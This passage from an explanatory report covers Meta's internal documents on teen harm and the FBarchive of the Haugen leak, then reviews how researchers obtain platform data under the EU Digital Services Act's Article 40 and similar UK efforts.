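Other evidence suggests that the problem at Meta went beyond one study. Documents unsealed in October 2026 show that the company rebuffed internal efforts to study its effect on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. A month earlier, a judge had told Meta to re-examine 300 documents it was withholding under attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation used in logs of withheld documents. The hats may have been a joke, but employees would have needed to know about the practice to understand it.

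Companies may also write less down after seeing their memos quoted in court. A manager who once explained a rejection in writing can explain it in a call instead. If managers do this, frank memos about engagement will become rarer after 2021 even if decisions stay the same, and their absence will be weak evidence that anything has improved.

### What researchers can obtain

Anyone can now read many of the documents that Haugen took. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab received roughly 20,000 images of more than 800 documents, dating from 2016 onwards. It opened them to the public in October 2023 as FBarchive. Readers need only a free account, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Meta had asked for more than 800 redactions. Fortune (2023) reported that the Harvard team made about 160, nearly all to remove the names of junior employees or outsiders. The news site Gizmodo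 also published documents from the leak, and *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, introduces them.

These archives let a reader check whether a famous quotation came from a decision memo or a comment thread, and what objections colleagues raised in reply. But one departing employee selected the documents, so they can't show how typical they are of the company's records. Meta says researchers can also reanalyse data from the 2020 election experiments through a University of Michigan archive.

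Researchers have lost other sources of data. X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share public data with researchers. It also lets researchers request non-public data to study serious risks, if a national regulator approves them first. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most requests because most of the platforms have their European base there. Before the Act, such access depended on the platforms' goodwill, according to the regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

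Getting approval for data access has been hard. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data in October 2025, on the day the application portal opened. Their team wanted to study paid political content and asked for reported posts and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, among other things. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. The team failed to prove that they were university researchers because they had submitted documents in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure, involving university lawyers and security staff from the start.

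Regulators had received 49 applications by May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not approved any request for non-public data by mid-September. Bruns (2026) summarises the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

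Weller also said that researchers had asked for data from the platforms' own A/B tests, the randomised experiments behind launch decisions. Those results would supply much of the missing denominator. But researchers need to know roughly what to ask for, and Weller called the data catalogues that platforms must publish superficial. According to a summary of Annabell (2026) in *Regulating a floating signifier*, platforms also tend to interpret "data" as aggregated, predefined datasets. Under that interpretation, a researcher might get a table of test results but not the memo explaining why managers rejected a change.

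The Act's yearly risk assessments and audits are easier to get. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) presents a public library of these reports, with an AI search assistant that returns passages and their page references. Companies write the assessments to explain how they are dealing with risks, so the reports are a better guide to the safeguards they adopted than to those they rejected. The auditor of Meta's American settlement may see tests of changes that Meta never launched, but the auditor's reports will apparently stay confidential.

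A British taskforce funded by Smart Data Research UK examined three further ways for researchers to get platform data, according to Boutopoulou, the lead author of its report. The first is clearer rules, which would make it safer for researchers to collect public posts automatically. The second is for users to donate their own data. The third is an independent body with legal powers, which could obtain privately held platform data that researchers couldn't get in the other two ways. A 2025 law allows the government to set up a system of access for researchers, but the government has yet to decide how such a body would be run, what it would cost and which data it could demand.
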